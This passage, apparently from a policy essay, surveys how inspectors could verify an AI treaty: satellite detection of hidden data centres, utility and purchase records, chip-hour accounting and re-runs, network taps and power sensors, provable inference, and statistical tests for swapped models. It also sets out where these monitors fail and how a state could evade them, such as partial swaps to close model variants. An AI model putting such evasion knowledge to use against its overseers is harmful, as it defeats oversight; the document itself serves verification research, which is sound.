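| Hidden chips | Omaha's expected chips, 2028 | Omaha's chips, 2026 | Horinger's chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 6 MW | 15 MW | 27 MW |
| 100,000 H100e | 57 MW | 155 MW | 270 MW |
| 500,000 H100e | 280 MW | 770 MW | 1,400 MW |

At Omaha's 2026 efficiency, 10,000 H100e draw roughly as much electricity as a car factory, or as much as one of the largest offshore wind turbines produces at full output. A site with 100,000 would use as much as a small aluminium smelter and need its own modest gas-fired power station. A site with 500,000 would take about three-quarters of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

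The lower threshold suggested earlier, 5,000 H100e, corresponds to between 3 and 14 MW. The power needed will fall, because the work chips do per watt increases about 1.6-fold each year, according to figures that Scher and Thiergart use. If better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold a year, a job that takes 15 MW today would take less than 1 MW in two years. That assumes the state can get the newest chips. A state that relies on smuggled older chips or less efficient ones made at home would need more power, which would make its data centre easier to find.

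### What a large site looks like from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together help satellite analysts tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top, sit on the roof or around the building. Backup diesel generators stand in rows along its sides. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States the substation is usually an open grey lot full of metal frames, but in China and the Gulf it is often indoors.

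Construction gives the earliest warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) lists the stages an analyst can follow, from clearing the land through foundations, steel frame and roof to cooling equipment. It cites 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning. Before the roof goes on, the foundations can show how the rows of computers will be laid out. Free images with ten-metre pixels can show cleared land and new buildings. Identifying equipment requires commercial images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less, and counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimetres.

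Some images also show whether a finished site is running. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes an image with what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower at Horinger. In another image, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, when a spinning blade is in a different place.

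Thermal images can show activity more directly. In December 2025, SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, released one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, showing heat from the cooling systems and substations at a resolution of 3.5 metres (SatVu, 2025). SatVu has a commercial interest in the technique, but the physics is sound, since a site that draws 100 MW has to release nearly all of it as heat. However, heat from bitcoin mining looks the same from orbit as heat from training an AI model.

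### Measuring a site whose location is known

Epoch AI has the most developed public method for turning images into capacity. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units, and estimate what each can handle from its size and its number of fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

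Dividing by the cooling overhead removes the heat from lighting and power supplies, leaving the IT power. Analysts then work out the number of chips from the IT power, the power each chip draws, and estimates of which chips the owner had bought by that date.

One building at Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimated its cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, and figures in a permit give about 212 MW. Epoch AI had the true cooling capacity in only two cases, including this one, and reports that both estimates were nearly perfect. Against less direct reference figures, such as the power implied by a known number of chips, the model's estimates ranged from 77 to 118 per cent of the reference value. Epoch AI had tuned the model on those figures, so this range makes it look more accurate than it is. A separate analysis suggested that 80 per cent of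 estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The method also fails when there is little to count. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips pack more power into each rack. Still, analysts missed Iraq's calutrons in a similar way, because they were looking for something else.

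The Federation of American Scientists' study compares images of two sites with public statements about them. Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman, and an image from the day before confirmed this. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that builders had not finished the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

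The second site is xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published the capacity of one large substation there as 150 MW. Images showed a third substation of about the same size, so the study inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, and the utility's later statements agreed. Estimates from the cooling equipment were less precise, at 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW. Campaigners also counted 35 gas turbines in photographs taken from an aeroplane, at a site where xAI had been offered permits for 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

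Both cases resemble the work of treaty inspectors at declared sites, who would compare a statement with a picture. Estimating how many chips a site holds would be much harder. Cottier and Bye estimate that the chips running at Horinger total 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The interval is 21 times as wide as the 5,000 H100e threshold, so nobody could tell from orbit whether Huawei had added 5,000 H100e to a building it already runs. The estimate also relies on a published figure of about 76 per cent for how full the area's computer racks are, which a secretive state would have no reason to publish.

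### Finding a site whose location is unknown

Nearly all of this work began with a lead. Epoch AI finds sites mainly through company announcements, news reports, permits, social media and its own earlier databases, and then buys images of them. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched the county for large areas of freshly cleared land and recognised Amazon's usual buildings. They have sometimes found sites by accident, as when a search for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park turned up others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Even then, they were searching a place they knew had data centres. Horinger was not secret either, since land clearing there began after an official ceremony.

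Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest may be uncounted rather than hidden, because Epoch AI puts the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also notes that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. But this is what a skilled group achieved with commercial images when few owners were trying to hide anything.

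The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are not well suited to identifying data centres from scratch, partly because of cost. By its figures, commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. One set covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would therefore cost at least $144 million, and analysts would need new sets regularly to catch construction. They could save most of that by first using free images to find new buildings, and governments have their own satellites. Analysts would still have to work out which of the new buildings were data centres.

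Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The result fits their account of cooling. By their rounded figure, a site with 10,000 H100e needs about 10 MW, and it usually has large ground-level cooling towers even though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

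The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, however, so three per cent of the smaller ones would still be well over 100,000 buildings with a cooling tower of some kind. Most of those towers would be too small to confuse with a 10 MW array, but even a low error rate could produce more false alarms than inspectors can check. Suppose, as an invented example, that a search program catches every hidden site but also flags one ordinary building in a thousand. In a country with a million large buildings and one hidden site, inspectors would get about a thousand false alarms along with the real site.

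Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs of a data centre become less noticeable as the site gets smaller. The last column uses a 2023 estimate of the number of data centres worldwide, which probably missed many in China.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling visible outside | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Large cooling-tower arrays | 335 to 1,325 |
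| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The 5,000 H100e threshold falls between the first two rows, below the smallest size at which a satellite search has been shown to work. The 50,000 H100e threshold for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is well above that size. Images are therefore much better suited to ruling out a large undeclared programme than a small one, and only if the state is not trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out if they are actively concealed, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They also caution that the 10 MW limit rests on a single analysis of public images and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

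Scattering a training run over distant sites makes each one harder to recognise, just as shrinking does. Colocation data centres, where several companies rent space for their computers, are difficult for another reason. A satellite can show that the building exists and how much cooling it has, but not whose chips are inside. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, such sites make up more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres and hold about a fifth of its computing capacity. Cottier and Bye found a related problem at Horinger, where nearly identical three-storey buildings stand in three zones. They concluded that those in the northern zone probably hold no powerful AI chips, based only on the roofs having far fewer cooling towers.

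### Electricity and purchasing records

Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night, but a data centre draws a high and nearly constant load. An inspector with a utility's records could list every customer with such a load and ask each one to explain it.

The list would include many innocent customers. Koopmanschap and Barten mention smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals, as well as 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States totalling about 10,300 MW of capacity. A 10 MW load would stand out in the utility's records, but it wouldn't show that the customer was running AI. Unlike a satellite search, though, the records would give inspectors a finite list of names and addresses, and inspectors could cross off the known smelters and hospitals first.

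National electricity totals are no use for finding a hidden data centre. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates 30 GW with 2.5 per cent of China's power generation, which implies a total of 1,200 GW. A hidden site with 500,000 H100e on chips like Horinger's would add about 0.1 per cent to that total, and one with 10,000 would add about 0.002 per cent. Changes in the total caused by the weather would hide either increase.

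Inspectors would therefore need individual customers' records, which in a closed state belong to the suspected government or to companies it controls. State-owned companies run China's grid, for example. A treaty could require these companies to share their records, but inspectors would still rely on the suspected government for accurate ones. They could check a sample by installing their own meters at selected substations. A site with its own generators would not appear in the utility's records, although turbines large enough to supply it are visible from above, as they were at Colossus.

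Building permits have the same weakness. In the United States, a data centre's diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and many local governments publish these online. Epoch AI uses them to learn how many generators a site will have and how powerful they are. Even in China, a local government announced in September 2026 that one of the Horinger buildings had passed a completion filing. But officials can choose not to publish such notices for a secret site.

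The public record of data centres is uneven, and it is thinnest in some of the places where inspectors would most want it. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched news, government announcements and industry reports for data centre projects in 193 countries, and found 775 projects in 123 of them. They could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects. They also note that some countries deliberately underreport their computing infrastructure, with particular gaps for China.

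Equipment purchases may reveal a hidden data centre. A large site needs transformers, chillers and generators, and if the state buys them abroad, the sellers have records that it does not fully control. A treaty could require exporting states to report large sales, as the Additional Protocol does for nuclear equipment. Baker and colleagues include suppliers' public statements and confidential documents among the sources that could reveal hidden sites. However, hospitals, factories and office blocks buy the same equipment, and a state with its own manufacturers, such as China, need not import any of it.

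Spending on a hidden site could also reveal it. Epoch AI estimates capital costs at $38 billion per GW of IT power, of which $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities and the rest is for computers. At Omaha's efficiency, a site with 10,000 H100e would cost about $450 million, including roughly $140 million for everything except the computers. That would be hard to hide in a company's accounts but easy to hide in a large state's military budget. Baker and colleagues suggest financial audits to check whether an organisation's cash flows add up. They note that the organisation could forge the documents, but think this would be harder if employees had a safe way to report it.

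### Why satellite images are only a supplement

Baker and colleagues use the term "layer" only for a method that could, if fully developed, verify compliance on its own. Their six layers include security features built into chips, devices attached to chips, and interviews with staff. They class satellite and aerial images as one of 15 supplementary methods, alongside financial audits, suppliers' records and public information. In their view, each of these either covers too little to complete any of the four subgoals or is "clearly circumventable even if implemented well". They could outline a plausible defence against every way they found of defeating the six layers, but could not do so for satellite images. These show only the outside, so a state that is careful enough about a building's appearance and location can defeat them.

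That ranking seems right for a determined state, but it understates one advantage of satellites, which is that they need no permission from the state under inspection. Aircraft need access to its airspace, and meters and utility records need its cooperation. If a state refuses to join a treaty or withdraws from one, as North Korea did from the NPT, satellite images may be among the few sources left. An AI treaty could protect them by banning deliberate concealment from satellites, as the 1972 agreements did.

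Baker and colleagues also point out that building in an unusual way to avoid satellites tends to be more expensive and to involve more contractors, any of whom might talk. A satellite search could therefore make the other methods more likely to work even if it found nothing.

Satellites are also useful once inspectors have an address from another source. The Federation of American Scientists notes that old images are easier to get than new ones, so inspectors can see when building began, when the cooling equipment arrived and roughly how large the site was at each stage. The IAEA did this at Fordow, where images showed construction years before the date Iran gave. Inspectors who received a tip about a hidden data centre could use archived images to estimate how long its chips might have been running.

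## How would undeclared work be found inside a declared data centre?

A satellite can show that a declared data centre is busy, and inspectors can count its chips, but neither shows whether the chips are doing the jobs that the owner reported. To check this, most proposals rely on compute accounting, which compares the work a data centre reports with the work its chips could have done.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes such audits for AI companies that agree to slow their research. The audits would cover subgoals 1A and 2A in the RAND framework.

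### Counting chip-hours

The unit of account is the chip-hour, one chip available for one hour:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of declared jobs − confirmed idle chip-hours

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the log of declared jobs adds up to 6.6 million. Before allowing for idle chips, 600,000 chip-hours, or 8.3 per cent, are unaccounted for, equivalent to 833 chips running undeclared work all month.

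At 40 per cent utilisation, 833 H100s would do about 9 × 10²³ FLOP in that month, just under the MIRI draft's limit for a new training run and almost nine times its limit for further training of an existing model. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same chips about nine and a half years, so a single gap of this size could not hide a frontier training run. But six data centres with the same gap would have about 5,000 unexplained chips between them, the lower threshold suggested earlier. Running a finished model would be easier to hide, since 833 chips could hold 52 copies of the weights of the invented model used earlier and work on about 8,000 tasks at once.

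Much of the gap may have innocent causes. Some chips are spares, some are waiting for repair, and some sit in new racks that are not yet switched on. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of an AI company's computing in which 7 per cent is idle. In the example above, that share would account for 504,000 chip-hours and leave 96,000 to explain, equivalent to 133 chips running all month. Inspectors can make that deduction only if they have evidence beyond the owner's word that the chips were idle, which is one reason to want power meters.

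### Re-running declared jobs

A log with consistent totals can still be false, because an entry may describe a different job from the one that ran or list more chip-hours than the job needed. The most direct test is to rerun some of the logged work.

The owner would store a record of what is needed to repeat each job, including the code, the data, the starting weights and the result, and send inspectors a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. Once inspectors have the hash, the owner cannot alter the record without being caught. The hash reveals almost nothing about the record's contents.

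Inspectors would wait until then to choose entries at random. A trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides can guard, would repeat the selected work and compare the results with the stored ones.

Sampling reduces the computation needed to check the declared work. Suppose the 6.6 million declared chip-hours are divided into 66,000 segments of 100 chip-hours, and 1 per cent of the segments are false. Re-running 300 segments chosen at random would expose at least one false segment about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). That takes 30,000 chip-hours, or less than half a per cent of the declared work, so about 42 chips of the same type could do it in a month.

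Different types of chip round numbers slightly differently, and over a long training run the differences build up until an honest re-run no longer matches the original. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* identifies this as a key obstacle to having an auditor replicate training, and its solution starts with higher-precision arithmetic. If inspectors accept approximate matches instead, they have to decide how large a difference they will attribute to rounding.

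The hours are harder to check than the results. Suppose the chip-hours in the log are based on 40 per cent utilisation, but good engineers could have run the declared jobs at 45. The same work would then need only 5.9 million chip-hours, freeing about 730,000, which is more than the visible gap. This capacity would be missing from the account even if every declared job passed its re-run. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation that a given job could reach on a given cluster as an open research challenge. Until someone can do this to within a few percentage points, compute accounting will be much less precise than its arithmetic suggests.

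Inspectors also have to recognise when several declared jobs belong together, because one large training run could be split into many small entries. Seferis and Fist studied this problem from a cloud provider's position and concluded that detecting such splitting is probably feasible.

Inspectors do not have to succeed every time. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by the researcher Naci Cankaya, borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from cryptography. This is an opponent who will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden, so it is deterred when:

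chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a monthly audit had a 20 per cent chance of catching a continuing violation, a year of audits would catch it 93 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹²), assuming the audits were independent. They would not be independent if the state had found a weakness it could exploit every month, and Cankaya notes that a state could test its methods in private on a copy of the inspectors' equipment.

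### What could watch the chips

Inspectors can check logged work by re-running it, but to find work that was never logged they need evidence from the machines themselves. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe would supply that evidence.

| Layer | What it observes | What inspectors must trust | What was still missing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The software the chip runs and, potentially, the model and data | The chip's designer, its factory and its suppliers | A way to check a finished chip against its published design; well-vetted open designs in leading chips |
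| Network taps | Data that chips send one another | The taps, their wiring and the cluster that analyses the data | Suitable taps; software that can show a cluster ran only the declared job |
| Analogue sensors | Physical effects of computing, such as power use | The sensors, the server enclosures and the cluster that re-runs jobs | Reliable predictions of a job's power use; tamper-proof enclosures; tests for deceptive code and data |

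Two of the chip features that could help inspectors find undeclared work already exist in some form. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential Computing keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it, and lets the chip sign a statement about the software it has loaded. Chips with stronger versions of these features could record traces of their own activity for inspectors to analyse in confidence. Baker and colleagues think that checks built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

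This method relies on the chip to report on itself, so the report is only as trustworthy as the chip. As with location checks, rivals would have to trust each other's designs. Cankaya's draft takes the strictest position, treating any digital device as untrustworthy, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made it domestically.

Chips in a large job exchange data constantly, and a device called a tap can copy this network traffic as it passes. In Cankaya's design, the tap is too simple to reprogram. It gives inspectors only hashes of the traffic, while the owner keeps the data. Inspectors later choose random time periods, and the owner has to load the data from those periods into a sealed evaluation room. Machines there check the data against the hashes and release an answer in a format agreed beforehand, such as whether the traffic came from a permitted model.

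Two sets of taps from different supply chains could compute the same hashes, so neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The draft relies heavily on people and cameras instead. Inspectors would continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the tap cables, who enters the building and which machines they touch, and would examine other components at random. Each tap covers only the cable it is fitted to, so inspectors would also need a reliable plan of the whole network.

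In the draft, Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The goal is still to identify every pass of data through a model, because totals such as the FLOP in a training run give too little information to tell whether a state is following rules on particular models.

In the newest study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a coil around the power supply to a GPU, the most common type of AI chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU idled, trained models and ran them (inference). Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to only the idle and inference recordings, so the monitor learned the pattern of permitted work without needing examples of cheating.

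The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short recordings of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous use, it detected all 188 episodes of training interleaved with declared inference, after a median of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for one chip, but 10,000 chips monitored at that error rate would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, too many for inspectors to manage. The 8.8-hour figure is based on a single false alarm, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Inspectors could reduce the number by investigating only chips that raise repeated alarms, and the three-second delay leaves plenty of time for this.

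The method also depends on an accurate recording of declared work. If the recording is incomplete, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, so the fault is obvious. If the operator has corrupted the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording themselves.

Kimpson's monitor separates training from inference, but enforcing a treaty based on safety proofs would also require detecting unverified models that are running inference. To do this from the current alone, a monitor would have to tell one model's inference from another's, which is a harder test than the one Kimpson reports.

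### Matching the running model to a proven one

Under a treaty that requires proofs, inspectors could check whether the model in use has a valid proof. This test is simpler than the one in Dean and Larsen's scheme, which requires auditors to decide whether each job improves AI capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that this is hard to define and has many edge cases.

The treaty body would store a hash of every proven system. The hash would have to cover the weights, the code that runs them, and any filters or monitors that the proof assumes. Inspectors would compute the same hash at the data centre and check whether it matched the stored one.

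The fingerprint must match exactly, and even storing the same weights with fewer digits changes it. Developers routinely do this to make models run faster, so each variant would need its own certificate, or a proof general enough to cover a stated family of variants.

Hashing a file on a disk also doesn't show that the chips are using that file. Inspectors could check this by re-running a random sample of replies with the hashed weights, but the owner would then have to allow its weights onto a trusted cluster.

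Cryptography offers a way round this. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The provider first commits to a set of weights, and the proof then shows, without revealing the weights, that they produced the reply. Anthropic suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

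Unlike safety proofs, FlashProve's proofs show which model produced a reply, but not whether that model is safe. If the two were combined, a safety proof would cover the weights behind a given commitment, and FlashProve would show that those weights produced the reply.

Proving inference with FlashProve takes a lot of computation, but perhaps not a prohibitive amount. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. The commitment takes about 39 minutes, once per model. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds, but producing proofs needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

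Proving every reply would take more GPU time than any data centre could spare, so inspectors would sample here too. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7 per cent to the GPU time, and one in ten thousand about 0.7 per cent. Even at the lower rate, if an unproven model had written 30,000 of the logged replies, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one proof that the owner could not produce.

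Pogorelec also reports that the developers do not promise that the research paper, the formally proved protocol and the running code agree exactly. States would want to check closely how well the three match before relying on the system.

FlashProve can show that a logged reply came from a proven model, but it provides no evidence about unlogged replies. Inspectors would still need compute accounting, taps or sensors to show that the chips had no time for other work.

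The fingerprint test also cannot cover everything a data centre legitimately does. A new model has no proof while developers are training it, or while they are running it to find out whether a proof is possible. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers it more technically demanding to check that training follows agreed rules than to check that chips only run permitted models, though the former would let some training continue. A proof treaty would need both checks, because it restricts deployment but allows training. It could make them easier by confining training and testing to separate halls, where inspectors re-run declared jobs, and allowing only fingerprinted models everywhere else.

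### Chips that run only proven code

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, would go further and prevent unverified systems from running at all. Their paper *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) starts from proof-carrying code, an older idea in computer security in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys stated rules and the recipient checks the proof before running it. They would build the check into hardware, so that a chip would not run a program without a valid proof.

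*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) sets out a related design, "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". A mechanism added to AI chips would verify compliance with an agreement and could enforce it automatically. In one version, a separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure checks what the AI chip is doing. The designs would be fully open source so that every party could audit them, and are meant to withstand tampering even by states.

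The treaty body could check a system's certificate once and sign the system's fingerprint. A chip would then need to verify only the signature, which takes a fraction of a second, instead of repeating the whole proof check each time. This is much simpler to build, but whoever controls the signing key could switch off other countries' AI. Baker and colleagues worry about verification tools that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

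The chip also has to identify which programs need a proof. A language model and a weather forecast consist largely of the same kinds of multiplication, and both reach the chip as short routines. If the rule covered every program, ordinary scientific software would need safety proofs. Limiting it to AI would require the chip to recognise AI reliably, and Baker and colleagues still consider it an open problem to identify a chip's workload when the owner may have obscured it.

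The biggest objection is that the chips already in use lack the feature, and Baker and colleagues note that owners may have to replace insecure ones. Replacing the world's stock as of the end of 2025 would cost nearly $700 billion at that year's H100 price of roughly $31,000, although newer chips would supply the same computing power for less. Cankaya adds that AI hardware takes years to go from design to delivery.

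Network taps and sensors avoid much of this delay because inspectors could fit them to existing machines. Baker and colleagues treat flexible guarantees partly as an advanced form of network tap, with simple versions that might be retrofitted and the strongest ones needing redesigned hardware next to the chip. But inspectors could not retrofit chips in an undeclared building, and a state that makes its own chips could leave the built-in rule out of some. A rule built into new chips would therefore be most useful at declared sites, where inspectors can already go.

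### How close the tools were in late 2026

The field grew during the year. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). An earlier workshop in Berkeley, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, had drawn about 40. Participants in the Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on a minimum product: devices fitted to existing data centres and a verification cluster that can release very little information. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya's report on the Berkeley workshop, described the technical demonstrations as still at an early stage and short of talent and money. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described the people building this technology as a small group of engineers.

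The published prototypes are also small. Kimpson measured the current drawn by a GPU, and FlashProve's prover ran on a single H100. Neither result shows how the methods would perform across thousands of chips owned by a government trying to evade detection. In 2025 Baker and colleagues called for pilot programmes, such as voluntary trials by companies, and for adversarial testing.

Larsen and Dean (2026) give the most specific figure for overall accuracy. They propose that AI companies log every job with its owner, chip type and running time, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They argue that this basic version would not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under strong pressure. In their blog post on the proposal, they cautioned that they were not very confident in any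 given detail.

If the error means 6 per cent of all chip-hours, it would equal 600 chips at the 10,000-chip data centre and about 12,000 at Google's Omaha site, which has 199,000 H100e. The Omaha figure is more than twice the 5,000 threshold. Errors that are tolerable at one site add up to a dangerous total across a large country. The estimate also covers only companies that have agreed to disclose their computing, and a state with its own intelligence service would be harder to check.

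Some methods are expected to take longer to prepare than others. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates which ones governments could put in place securely with a year's notice.

| Method | Secure within a year? |
|---|---|
| Removing the fast cables between racks of chips | Yes |
| Limiting the speed of those connections | Yes, to 100 kilobits per second |
| Re-running a sample of outputs | Probably |
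| Making chips prove that their spare time or memory is full of harmless work | Probably, but without a robust demonstration so far |
| Regularly wiping the chips' memory | Perhaps impractical |

Cankaya has since called the second version of the draft outdated because FlashProve-type cryptographic proofs would be usable sooner than Cankaya had expected. These proofs could replace the sealed evaluation room, one of the most cumbersome parts of the design.

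None of this was ready to deploy at the start of December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by a writer who disclaims expertise. The writer argues that if states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the centres to reopen.

The measures closest to ready would do the least to enforce a treaty about deployment. Cutting the cables between racks, for example, would stop a data centre from training a very large model but not from running an unverified model, because 16 H100s can hold a large trained model and fit in two ordinary servers.

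## Can an unverified system be recognised once it is in use?

Anyone who runs an unverified system presumably wants to use it, and that use may reveal the system even if the chips do not. How much outsiders can learn depends on who can use it. Anyone can query a public service, but only staff can query a model kept inside a company or ministry. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights, without telling even the developer.

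### Testing a public service from outside

Under a treaty that requires safety proofs, inspectors would easily notice a well-known AI service without a permit. It would be harder to detect a service that uses a certified model's name but runs a different model. Inspectors inside the data centre could compare the model's fingerprint with the certified one. They could also run a statistical test on the service's outputs using only a customer account, so they would not need the state's consent.

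Language models choose their words partly at random, so even an honest service rarely gives the same long answer twice, and one odd answer proves very little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole samples. Their test collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Then:

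distance = average similarity within the trusted sample + average similarity within the service's sample − 2 × average similarity between the two samples

In an invented example, two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two from the service also agree at 12, and an answer from the trusted copy and one from the service agree at only 8. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 8) = 8. If the service ran the same model, the distance would be close to zero. The test calculates how large a distance could arise by chance alone.

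Gao and colleagues altered open models in known ways, such as storing the weights with fewer digits, and tried to detect the changes from the models' answers. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, their test detected a median of 77.4 per cent of the changes when set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest services. It also usually detected further training, even after one short pass over new data, which would help inspectors catch an owner who had trained a certified model further. Swaps between different models were easier to detect, and the test caught all of them except some within Meta's Llama family, where it caught about three-quarters.

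The test then flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Testing each service cost less than a dollar. But a flag shows only that the answers differ, which can happen with honest companies too. They choose how random the answers should be (a setting called temperature) and often add hidden instructions before the customer's question. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites a study in which added instructions made the test reject honest services 67 per cent of the time.

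*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness, that a provider may recognise a test and treat it specially. The method compares each answer with many from a local copy of the model and avoids question patterns that a provider could spot. But it has the same problem with hidden instructions, and it wrongly rejected 53 per cent of honest services in the study that Parikh cites.

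A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate honest variation from substitution. The auditor runs the certified model on each answer that the service returned and measures how surprising the model finds it:

score = (surprise of the answer − surprise the model would expect) ÷ normal spread

A legitimate change of settings shifts all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores centre on zero. Answers from another model still stand out after this adjustment. The auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold based on many legitimate settings. If the scores followed a normal curve exactly, fewer than one legitimate answer in 200 would score above 3.

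The test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a tenth of the answers were swapped, it detected the swap with 200 requests at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. The table shows the detection rates for one model, Qwen3.8-27B, under ordinary users' settings.

| Model that replaced it | 5% of answers swapped | 10% | 25% |
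|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The bottom row is discouraging for inspectors, because a developer under a proof treaty would be most tempted to run an unproven update of a certified model, which is a very close relative. The older tests did worse in the same study, and detected no swaps once TokenRhythm had calibrated them to tolerate the same honest variation. But TokenRhythm adapted those tests itself, and partial swaps are harder to detect than the complete swaps that Gao and colleagues mostly studied.

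A treaty could remove some of the legitimate variation. If the permit fixed the temperature and the hidden instructions along with the weights, inspectors could compare the service with one known configuration, and any change to it would need approval. They could also compare the service with the certified model, as API-TAIL requires, if the developer let a trusted cluster run it.

Parikh's own method does not need access to a model's weights. It compares a model's one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" with a record of how 94 models usually reply. If one model answered "petrichor" in six of its eight recorded replies and another never did, a new "petrichor" makes the first model about 61 times as likely as the second to have written it. With forty such answers, the method identified the right model 92.5 per cent of the time, against 1.1 per cent for a random guess.

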